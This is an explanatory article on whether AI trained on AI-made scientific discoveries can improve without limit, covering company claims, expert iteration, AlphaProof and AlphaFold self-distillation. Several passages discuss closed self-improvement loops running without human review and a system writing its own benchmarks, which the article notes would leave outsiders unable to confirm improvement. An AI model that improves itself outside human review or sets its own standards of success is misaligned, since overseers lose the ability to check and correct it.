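# AI trained on AI-made scientific discoveries, and the claim that this leads to open-ended self-improvement

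## The claim and the loop it describes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do part of the work of science. They propose new materials and drug molecules, search for proofs, and write the software that runs an experiment. Some researchers and companies expect much more. They expect an AI system to make a discovery in biology, materials science, mathematics or physics, to learn from it, and so to become a system that can make a better one. Repeated often enough, the cycle would carry AI past everything human scientists know and then keep going. Call this cycle the discovery loop. (A company founded in August 2026 took the same two words for its name; with capital letters, Discovery Loop means the company.)

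In the strongest form of the claim, the loop runs without people and never ends. David Silver, who helped build the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, has since founded Ineffable Intelligence. In *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, Kahn (2026) cites a person familiar with Silver's thinking, who says the company will aim for "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Superintelligence here means AI smarter than any human, and possibly smarter than all of humanity together. Another young company, Recursive, takes biological and cultural evolution as its model because it says these processes "have no ceiling and keep innovating forever".

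A claim of that size is easier to examine in pieces. For it to be true, five things have to happen:

1. An AI system produces scientific results that nobody had before.
2. Something checks the results and separates the right ones from the wrong ones.
3. An AI system learns from the results that pass.
4. The learning makes the system better at discovering, which is more than knowing one additional fact.
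5. The gain repeats, round after round, without limit.

Each of these links can hold while the next one fails. Software can list ten thousand new crystal structures that no laboratory has time to make, so the results go unchecked. A laboratory may confirm one of the crystals and publish it, but one more article may have no noticeable effect on an AI system trained on trillions of words. A model trained on thousands of confirmed proofs in one branch of algebra may improve only in that branch. Gains can also continue forever without exceeding a fixed limit. If the first round raises a system's success rate by 10 percentage points, the next by 5, the next by 2.5 and so on, the total gain will never exceed 20 points.

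AlphaZero completed most of the cycle within chess. It played against itself, with the rules determining who won, then trained on those games and played better. According to Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), nine hours of this took it past Stockfish 8, then the leading chess program. But this improvement has a limit, because perfect play exists in chess. People also had to design AlphaZero's successor, since skill at chess did not make AlphaZero any better at doing so.

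The probabilities of the links also multiply. If each of the five links has a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a probability of about 0.33. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the events that might lead to human extinction, arguing that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway.

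Public discussion of the loop often conflates three claims that require different evidence. A result that scientists reached sooner with AI's help is enough to show that AI assists science. Showing that AI's results improve later AI requires building or training a system with those results and comparing it with a system that lacks them. Showing that the cycle runs without people requires finding out who picked the problem, who accepted the answer, and who decided to train on it. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026), Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, moves from one claim to another within two sentences. He first reports that his company's automated research system has outperformed years of human optimization. He then predicts, "As our research loops run autonomously, that advantage will compound." The benchmark results he has just mentioned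 do not establish this prediction.

How far people have left the loop depends partly on definitions. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and sorted systems by who validates an improvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic source, such as a proof checker, provides the validation signal, while people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe systems with a human on the loop. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that outsiders can observe practice inside the leading AI companies only through what those companies publish, so closed loops may be more common than the literature suggests.

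### Training data, reinforcement learning and verifiers

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training program sets the weights using training data, which is mostly text for a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT. The program shows the model a passage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. An AI-made discovery can enter the training data as a finished paper, a table of laboratory measurements, or a step-by-step record of the attempt that led to it. A paper teaches a model what someone found, while a record of the attempt, including its dead ends, comes closer to teaching it how to find things. A model can also read a paper while it works on a task, but this doesn't change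 its weights.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from feedback on its own actions rather than from examples to copy. It takes an action, usually in a game or a simulator, and receives feedback on whether the action helped it towards a goal. The feedback is a number called the reward, and the training program changes the model's weights to maximize the average reward. Suppose a model attempts a problem a hundred times and three attempts earn the reward. Training makes the steps in those three more probable, and next time perhaps six succeed. If all hundred fail and earn zero, the program cannot distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones. Developers of language models already add some reinforcement learning after the reading phase. Kahn explains that the feedback there often comes from people, sometimes as a thumbs up or thumbs down.

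A verifier determines which attempts are rewarded by checking whether their results are right. It may be a proof checker, a test suite for software, a simulation, an experiment or a human expert, and these differ widely in cost and reliability. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for checks that are guaranteed to be sound and call the others judges. The broader sense is more useful for science, because hardly any check outside mathematics comes with a guarantee. When real discoveries are rare, even a small error rate can leave most of the accepted results false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate discoveries are real, and a verifier passes all of those and 5% of the rest. It accepts 100 real discoveries and 495 false ones, so a model trained on everything it accepted learns from a collection that is about five-sixths wrong.

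In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. Der Spiegel (2026) describes it for lay readers as a model that programs a more powerful copy of itself, which builds a still more powerful copy, and so on. The discovery loop only partly overlaps with this process. A better training method can go straight into the next AI system, but a better battery does nothing for the AI that found it unless the system learned something from the work of finding it. This is roughly why several of the companies that promise automated science plan to begin with automated AI research.

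What counts as "improved" again depends on a verifier, and Chen and colleagues base the main distinction in their survey on this. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external standard, and it converges. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery by which the system improves, with no fixed external standard. Almost all the work in the 1,250 papers they survey is bounded.

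### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all intellectual tasks could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument relies on machine design and gives no special place to experiments on nature. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from the early 2000s, specifies the same ambition precisely. It is a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite will serve its goal. No verifier is stricter, but such proofs are very hard to find for any program complicated enough to be interesting. Chen and colleagues describe both proposals as theoretical endpoints, set out decades before any system could plausibly attempt them.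 Schmidhuber has not become more cautious; he told Der Spiegel that "the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power."

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who later co-founded Recursive, dropped the requirement for proof. His 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms proposed that researchers stop designing each component of an intelligent system by hand and let a search process invent the architectures, learning rules and training environments. In a more recent essay, *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing. He also writes that open-endedness, the property Recursive wants to use, carries its own risks, because open-ended algorithms are creative, surprise their makers and "produce endless discovery".

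Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to science itself in *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish AI that supports scientists' existing work, by extracting information from the literature or speeding up workflows, from AI that might find new laws of nature by itself. For the latter, they propose a cycle in which AI forms a hypothesis, tests it through automated experiments, evaluates the results and adds them to the store of knowledge from which the next hypothesis comes. They argue for removing people mostly on the grounds that people cherry-pick data, look for confirmation and find replication tedious. Scientists would guide the system at first, then let it explore regions that humans might never reach.

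The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiment. It cautions that automation without human input easily overfits, meaning that it fits the quirks of its data and misses the underlying pattern. Only a few systems had completed the full cycle when the paper was written. The paper also acknowledges that teams of humans and machines may turn out to be the most productive.

The latest step is an April 2025 paper in which Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, announced an "Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predicted that new agents would reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience, and that experience would eventually far outpace the human data behind today's systems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* adds that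 these agents would adapt over months or years, instead of training once as current models do, and would rely on world models, which are internal simulations that predict the consequences of an action.

Not everything an AI produces counts as "experience". Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* the two call synthetic (machine-generated) data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so every approximation needs constant correction from outside. A discovery made by AI could be either experience or synthetic data. For example, a measured melting point is experience, but a predicted one that nobody has compared with a real sample is synthetic data, however good the model.

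### Who argues for it now

The most prominent advocates today run or finance companies whose value depends on the claim. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, puts Ineffable's value at $5 billion. Recursive raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, and Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion before publishing any results. The advocates' statements are sales pitches as well as arguments, but the arguments differ enough between companies to deserve separate consideration.

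Silver argues that human knowledge limits language models in two ways, because they learn first from what people have written and then from what people approve of. To go beyond it, he said on a DeepMind podcast, AI systems must "actually figure things out for themselves". Kahn illustrates the second limit with AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The program's thirty-seventh move in the second game looked like a mistake to every expert commentator, but it later proved to be a key to the win. If human raters had been giving the reward, they might well have punished the move. Ineffable therefore wants to use no human material at all. "No pre-training," write two of its investors, Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The system is to learn everything by acting, "from elementary motor skills through to profound intellectual breakthroughs", as Sequoia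 Capital's *Ineffable Intelligence* puts it. It would then learn from each result almost as soon as it produced it, with no archive of discoveries in between.

The Go example is weaker evidence than it seems. Observers could tell that move 37 was good because the game ended the same day with a winner, whereas a strange hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease may take ten years to confirm or refute. Zenil and colleagues had already observed that AI's successes in chess, Go and protein folding came from problems with a well-defined measure of performance, and that none of them had yielded a new fundamental law. AlphaGo also trained first on records of human games, which DeepMind dropped only in later versions. Silver may be right that human judgement caps what a model can learn, but most of science may not have a better way to judge ideas.

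Periodic Labs, founded in 2025 by Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, formerly of Google, wants to use laboratory experiments as that judge. It argues that the leading models have already used up the internet's text, which Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* (2025) estimates at about 10 trillion tokens. New data must therefore come from elsewhere, and experiments can keep supplying it. In its founding statement, reproduced by Marginal Revolution, the company says that autonomous laboratories yield gigabytes of data per experiment that "exists nowhere else", including negative results, which scientists seldom publish. The negative results may be the most valuable part, since a model trained only on journals gets few examples of what does not work. In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI*, Çubuk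 adds that in solid-state physics "theory and simulations are not enough".

The timing has to do with equipment, since robots can now mix, grind and characterize powders cheaply and repeatably enough to run at high volume, according to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*. Periodic's stated aims are more modest than Ineffable's. It wants superconductors that work at higher temperatures, and hopes to automate materials design more broadly. Its argument gives the most weight to checking results, but leaves open how much a model learns from a gigabyte of X-ray measurements and whether what it learns about powders is useful elsewhere.

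Recursive, whose full name is Recursive Superintelligence, would start with AI research, which needs no laboratory materials. "AI is code, and AI can code," Socher says in Amazon's announcement, and he argues that closing this loop properly would make it possible to automate the scientific method, beginning with AI research. The company argues that as computing power and data have grown, AI-driven processes have replaced methods that people designed by hand, and that the design of AI should go the same way. Co-founder Tim Rocktäschel gives another reason to automate science, which is that knowledge eventually grows too fast for people to take in, and only automated science can get past that barrier. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* traces this idea to the novelist Stanisław Lem.

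Socher's slogan is true but incomplete, because the quality of an AI system depends on data, chips and electricity as well as code. A programmer who writes a promising change still has to train a model to find out whether it helps. The appeal to evolution also leaves out what testing requires. Evolution shows that an undirected process can keep producing new things for billions of years, but those things were tested across a whole planet, and evolution is not a precedent for doing this quickly.

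The investor GV expects Recursive's system to identify its own limitations, rewrite its own code and write its own benchmarks. The benchmarks deserve more attention than the headline ambition of a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs". If the system writes its own tests, it also sets the standard for its own improvement, which is how Chen and colleagues define open-ended self-improvement. A rising score would then no longer prove to an outsider that the system had improved.

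Sakana AI and Discovery Loop have plans similar to Recursive's. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes models that power an "AI Scientist", which in turn builds better models. Jeff Dean left Google to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Google would be both an investor and its cloud provider. Discovery Loop will follow the same order of work, automating machine learning research first, then applying the result to its own technology, and only then turning to medicines, solar energy and clean water. It believes its approach can solve "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. The restriction to measurable outcomes is a large one, since much of science consists of working out what to measure.

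Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that the company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models and infrastructure by December 2026, and that "we're starting to close the loop". He also writes that, "based on various metrics", his staff are ten times as productive per person as what they have seen elsewhere. Both figures are the company's own, and Dean does not name the metrics or say how many of the loops ended in an improvement.

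## Training on results a computer can check

In games, mathematics and programming, a computer can usually check a result within minutes, without a laboratory. Developers in these fields have already built the checking and learning steps of the discovery loop. Most use some version of expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) presented and tested on the board game Hex.

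The "expert" in expert iteration is a search program. It looks ahead through many possible continuations, so it chooses better moves than a neural network that picks a move without looking ahead. The network is the apprentice and learns to imitate the search's choices. The search then uses the improved network to decide which continuations to examine, so its choices improve too. Neither would improve much alone. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that what a search finds in one position can't be applied to a different one, while a network can generalize between positions.

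In an invented example of expert iteration in mathematics, developers collect 10,000 statements and the model tries to prove each one 50 times. A proof checker accepts at least one proof for 2,000 of the statements. The developers train the model on only the accepted proofs, and on the next pass it proves 2,600 statements. The 600 new proofs matter most because they are harder than any the model could learn from before, and training on them may let it prove a few hundred more statements. Once the collection has no unproved statements just beyond the model's ability, further rounds stop helping until someone adds new problems.

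*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) compared expert iteration with using the same computing power for proof search alone, without retraining, and found that expert iteration did far better. The model also learned to prove increasingly hard statements without any human-written proofs of them, as long as the collection covered a wide enough range of difficulty.

Filtering and retraining don't account for all the progress in this field. In *Lean-STaR* (2024), a model trained with expert iteration alone proved 43.0% of the test problems, while one that also wrote out its reasoning before each step proved 45.4%. *Lean-STaR* also warns that slow proof checking could limit the method.

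### AlphaZero and the advantages of a game

AlphaZero ran the same cycle on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Before each move, its network identified promising lines of play, and a search explored them to choose a move. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices more closely and predict the winner more accurately.

Three features of board games made this work. The rules are exact, so the program could always determine which moves were legal and who had won. A simulated game is the same as a real one, so AlphaZero could practice on millions of games using only computing power. And because AlphaZero played itself, its opponent was always equally skilled, and it won about half of its decisive games. Each result therefore gave it information about which moves were better, whereas a beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and can't tell which moves were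 less bad.

The network learned to judge which positions were worth examining. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a chess match while examining about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

*Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could master games as different as chess, shogi and Go. Shogi, for instance, has about 10<sup>71</sup> possible positions, compared with 10<sup>47</sup> for chess. The learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network could not play Go or prove a theorem about it, because its data and reward concerned only winning at chess.

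Mathematics has exact rules too, but *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* identifies two differences from games that make a simple copy of AlphaZero unlikely to work. The first is that a player has a limited number of legal moves, while the next step in a proof can be almost anything, including an expression nobody has written before. The second is that a theorem has no opponent, so if it is too hard, there is no easier version to practise on unless somebody creates one.

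### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's attempt to get around both problems. The company announced it in July 2024, and Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which proofs are written as code and the software checks every step.

A system like this needs many problems to practise on, but people have written few in Lean. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean statements. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) reports that about 1 million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, became about 80 million formal statements. The translations didn't have to be accurate, because AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, and a correct disproof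 is as useful for training as a correct proof. If the translator drops the word "positive" from a problem, the result may be false, but it is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can practise on.

AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game. The position is a text that lists what remains to be proved and what the system may assume. A move is a tactic, a command for Lean to carry out a proof step. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the new position. Chen and Jiang explain that the system loses one point for each step, so it learns to prefer short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, only the longest branch counts. If one step splits a theorem into a part that needs three further steps and a part that needs ten, the system loses eleven points. The search therefore starts with the part that looks hardest.

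The network estimates which tactics are worth trying and how many steps remain. Unlike AlphaZero, it began with a good deal of human knowledge. DeepMind trained it on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on human-written proofs from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, before letting it learn from its own attempts. David Silver, whose new company plans to use no human material, helped coordinate the project.

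During the main training, a program assigned problems to many copies of the prover. It favoured problems that AlphaProof had never solved or solved only some of the time, and it gave more search time to those that repeated attempts had failed to solve. Each proof or disproof that Lean accepted went back into the network's training. Chen and Jiang report that, as training continued, the system solved more problems and needed fewer search steps for problems it could already solve. The drop in search steps is good evidence that it had learned something about how to find proofs, beyond storing the ones it had found.

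For the hardest problems, DeepMind added test-time reinforcement learning. A language model writes many variants of the target problem, including special cases, generalizations, analogous problems, and versions with slightly different assumptions. These give AlphaProof something easier to learn from, as a weaker opponent would in a game. AlphaProof trains on these variants, sometimes for days, until it can solve the original. Mathematicians do something similar when they try a simple case first. Chen and Jiang say that this method often finds proofs that the general version of AlphaProof could not find even after days of searching.

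AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five of the 609 human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives their combined score as 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Two prominent mathematicians marked the solutions under the competition's rules. However, people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

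Evidence for the method comes from more than one company. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists several openly available Lean provers that rely on reinforcement learning, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2. The developers of another such prover, Kimina-Prover, have also trained on a single problem at test time. Cost is still an obstacle. Chen and Jiang estimate that training AlphaProof took tens of thousands of TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), far more than a university department can usually afford.

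AlphaProof's training counts as self-improvement under the definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026). The definition requires a learning loop that runs without continuing human supervision and builds each round on the output of earlier ones, but it allows outside helpers such as verifiers. However, AlphaProof improved within a setting that people had prepared. Chen and Jiang note that its contest problems use only concepts that Mathlib already contains, whereas research often means defining a new concept or asking a new question. The developers also acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the *Nature* paper.

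### Models that write their own problems

Even a million human-written problems is a finite supply. A model that could write its own, each slightly harder than the last, might never run out of problems to train on.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one language model to both set and solve puzzles about short computer programs. The model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A computer checks each answer by running the program. The model is rewarded most for setting puzzles it rarely solves, and not at all for setting puzzles it always or never solves. Although the puzzles were all about code, a model with 7 billion weights gained about 5 points on coding tests and about 15 on mathematics tests, which is more transfer than AlphaZero showed. The "zero" in the title refers only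 to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the outside check. It starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger is rewarded most when the Solver is right about half the time. The problems have no worked-out answers, so the system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct. If the Solver makes the same mistake every time, the system accepts that mistake as the right answer.

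One model with 8 billion weights had an average score of 49.2 on mathematics tests before training. Its score rose to 53.4 after the first round, 53.8 after the second and 54.7 after the third, so most of the gain came in the first round. Meanwhile, the share of correct answers in the training data fell from about 79% in the first round to about 63% in the third. This happened because the problems had become harder, as they must for the model to keep learning from them, and the model's vote was less reliable on harder problems.

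Several of the same researchers later wrote, in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), that unguided systems of this kind often level off quickly or even get worse. They mixed in a small share of human-written examples, which improved on R-Zero's results. Another remedy is to use formal proof, where a model can invent statements and Lean can check the proofs. In *STP* (2025), Dong and Ma trained a model to write conjectures that it could only just prove. The model then proved roughly twice as many statements in a large public collection as ordinary expert iteration, which had proved 13.2% of them.

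The newer systems in the 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues have the same problem when a model checks its own work. When a model writes both a program and its tests, the tests tend to share the program's mistakes. One system, CoSPlay, is designed to correct this by improving populations of programs and tests against each other. Another study found that models trained on images could learn to give more consistent answers while relying less on the image. Chen and colleagues conclude that the self-improvement demonstrated so far is strongest where the verifier is strongest. They rank formal proof checkers as the strongest verifiers and a model's assessment of its own work as the weakest.

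A sound verifier doesn't guarantee steady progress either. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher named Lin trained a model to write code, with a reward that depended only on whether the code worked. Training raised the success rate and then made it collapse within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward measured success correctly. Two standard techniques for keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself did not prevent the collapse.

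A problem can also be hard for a model without being worth solving. A model that sets problems can earn its reward forever with arithmetic on longer and longer numbers. Chen and Jiang argue that nobody yet knows how to turn mathematical depth or elegance into a reward, partly because the value of a new idea may become clear only decades later.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The results so far don't show whether a model whose scores rise has learned to do something new or only does more reliably what it could already do occasionally. If this training only adds reliability, then what the model learned beforehand limits what the self-improvement loop can achieve.

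Researchers test this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

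Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better when both had many attempts. The original models could already solve almost every problem that the trained models could. But learning from a stronger model's worked solutions extended what a model could do.

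Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for far longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed however many attempts it had. The improvement was largest where the original model had been weakest. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) cites earlier work on mathematics problems in ordinary language, in which reinforcement learning mainly made the model better at picking out answers it could already produce. For proofs in Lean, however, the paper reports that reinforcement learning raised the success rate at every number of attempts tried, and calls this a genuine improvement in ability.

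These findings conflict less than the debate about them suggests. A general language model has been trained on a lot of ordinary mathematics and very little Lean, so further training has more to add in Lean. A weak model given many attempts can also guess the final number in a word problem, which makes it look more capable than it is, but it is very unlikely to produce a complete formal proof by luck. AlphaProof's training on variants is further evidence that learning can find proofs that search alone does not, although the comparison comes from its developers.

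Greater reliability can also let a model complete long tasks that it couldn't before, even if it learns no new kind of step. Suppose a task takes 100 reasoning steps and the model has no chance to correct a mistake. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so for practical purposes it can't do it. At 99% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time.

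In the 2026 literature, Chen and colleagues cite a study identifying procedures that models can carry out but cannot learn from recorded examples. This matters for learning from discoveries because a complete record of a successful search, dead ends included, may fail to teach a model how to search. Overall, the evidence supports real gains in ability where a model starts out weak and a strict verifier guides it, but gives much less reason to expect them in areas that the model's training data already covers heavily.

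### Proofs of unsolved problems

All the training described so far used problems with known answers, or exercises that no mathematician would publish. The discovery loop requires results that are new to everyone, and AI systems now produce some. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, on 353 open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

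The Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each. If that figure also applies to the failures, each solution cost about 39 times as much, which is still cheap for solving a problem that had been open for decades. The low success rate is a serious problem for training, though, because expert iteration trains a model on its successful attempts, and about 97% of the problems yielded no proof.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement is what the mathematician meant. This did no harm in AlphaProof's training, because a problem mistranslated into Lean is still good practice. In research, however, a proof of a mistranslated problem may not be a discovery. In two of the Erdős problems, the system found proofs that relied on one meaning of "density" where the question needed another. It solved both again after the researchers corrected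 the wording. In a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, it first settled a version with real numbers, and Green then explained that he had meant complex ones. Contest problems can be mistranslated too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit of a widely used test set that found systematic differences between the original problems and their Lean versions.

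One result from AlphaProof Nexus complicates the case for specialized training. The full system could call on AlphaProof and on an evolutionary search that kept and ranked earlier attempts. In a basic version with neither, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model, wrote proofs and read Lean's error messages. This version also solved all nine problems that the full system had solved, at a higher cost on the harder ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the two only on those problems, but they see a general shift towards simple loops around stronger language models. The basic version carries only text from one attempt to the next, in an unfinished proof and a note on what went wrong. The model's weights stay the same, so solving one problem doesn't make it better at the next.

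The strongest version of the claim depends on training later models on the new proofs. As of October 2026, no laboratory appears to have said publicly that it does this with research-level proofs its own AI has found. Google DeepMind says that every verified proof reinforced AlphaProof, but it is describing the training for the olympiad. When the company announced a gold-medal result in 2025, it said that it had trained a version of Gemini with methods that could use more theorem-proving data, but it didn't say where the proofs came from. Laboratories keep most of their training data secret, so some may well be training on their own AI's research-level proofs. Material is available, since DeepMind has released its Lean proofs and in 2026 OpenAI published mathematics papers written by one of its models.

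Even if laboratories do train on such proofs, there are few of them. The 53 proofs from the Erdős problems and the encyclopedia are fewer than one for every million statements in AlphaProof's training set. They could matter only if a model learned far more from each one than from an ordinary exercise, or could turn each one into thousands of useful variants, as AlphaProof did with contest problems. No published experiment appears to have measured either effect.

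Another missing part is a supply of new questions. One of the theorems that AlphaProof Nexus proved was a conjecture about graphs that a program called Graffiti had generated in 1996. The proof came thirty years later, and people had carried the conjecture from one program to the other. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe joining automated conjecture and proof as an opportunity for the future.

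## Training on AI predictions that nobody has tested

Most sciences have no automatic checker like Lean. An AI system can predict a protein's shape in minutes, but a laboratory may need months to test the prediction. Developers can train the next model on these predictions without waiting for the tests. This works well enough in protein research that all the leading structure-prediction models do it. In other experiments, models trained on their predecessors' output got worse with each generation until they wrote nonsense. The outcome depends mostly on what else is in the training data and how developers choose which predictions to keep.

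### How AlphaFold 2 learned from its own predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and that shape largely explains what the protein does. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 unique proteins had a measured structure, compared with billions of known amino-acid sequences. The paper describes DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. In a blind test in 2020 on newly solved structures, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

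AlphaFold 2 also receives an alignment, a set of related sequences from other organisms lined up position by position. Two positions that tend to change together across many organisms are probably close to each other in the folded protein. Sequences are cheap to collect, so there are far more alignments than measured structures. Self-distillation is a way to use them.

DeepMind first trained a network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. That network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and DeepMind kept only the confident predictions. It then trained a new network of the same design from scratch, taking 75% of the training examples from those predictions and 25% from the PDB.

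The filter could accept part of a prediction and ignore the rest. According to *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, a blog post that compares how protein models use synthetic data, the filter used the range of probable distances that the network predicted for each pair of amino acids. If the ranges around one amino acid were hardly more specific than those for a random protein, the prediction contained little information about that part of the chain, and training skipped it.

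Jumper and colleagues report that self-distillation "considerably improves" accuracy. They measured this by removing the step and testing the resulting network on 87 protein domains from the blind test and 2,261 other chains unlike those in the training data. They plot the difference but give no number for it in the text. They also say the network reached high accuracy with PDB data alone, so self-distillation improved a system that already worked.

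The second network could learn from the first network's predictions partly because its task was harder. The first network made its predictions from full alignments, while the second had to arrive at the same structures from thinned-out alignments and cropped pieces of chain. Expert iteration also trains a network to match results produced with more evidence, but there the extra evidence comes from a search. The sequences also came from nature, so the alignments held information that the PDB structures lacked.

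Filtering predictions by confidence helps only if confidence correlates with accuracy. AlphaFold 2 gives each structure it predicts a confidence score, and on 10,795 chains newer than its training data, the score's correlation with actual accuracy was 0.76. The network learned to produce this score from comparisons of its predictions with measured structures, so the score is based on experiments even for a protein that nobody has measured. Other developers have used the score as a filter. *NeoaPred* describes a system that predicts which protein fragments might provoke an immune response. Its developers predicted 48,930 structures for training and kept the 7,860 with the highest scores, about 16%.

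A filter like this favours proteins the model already predicts well. According to the blog post, DeepMind chose its 355,993 sequences from those with at least 200 relatives in the alignment. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30, so the proteins it predicted least accurately were missing from the new training set, although training on thinned-out alignments may have helped with them indirectly.

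### Later models and the errors they inherit

AlphaFold 2's predictions soon became training data for other systems. The AlphaFold database covers more than 214 million sequences (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023, *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*). The PDB holds about 220,000 structures, so there are roughly a thousand predictions for every measured structure. Meta trained ESM-IF1, which proposes a sequence for a given shape, on about 12 million AlphaFold 2 predictions and a much smaller set of measured structures. ESM3, a later model that handles sequence, structure and function together, also used predicted structures on a large scale.

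The blog post gives these figures for five models that predict structures:

| Model | Predicted structures used | Where the predictions came from | Approximate share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 356,000 | An earlier version of itself | 75% |
| AlphaFold 3 | More than 41 million | AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3 | 50% |
| Boltz-2 | More than 5 million | AlphaFold 2 and Boltz-1 | 40% |
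| SeedFold | 26.5 million | AlphaFold 2 | 50% |
| OpenFold3 | 13 million | AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 | 97% |

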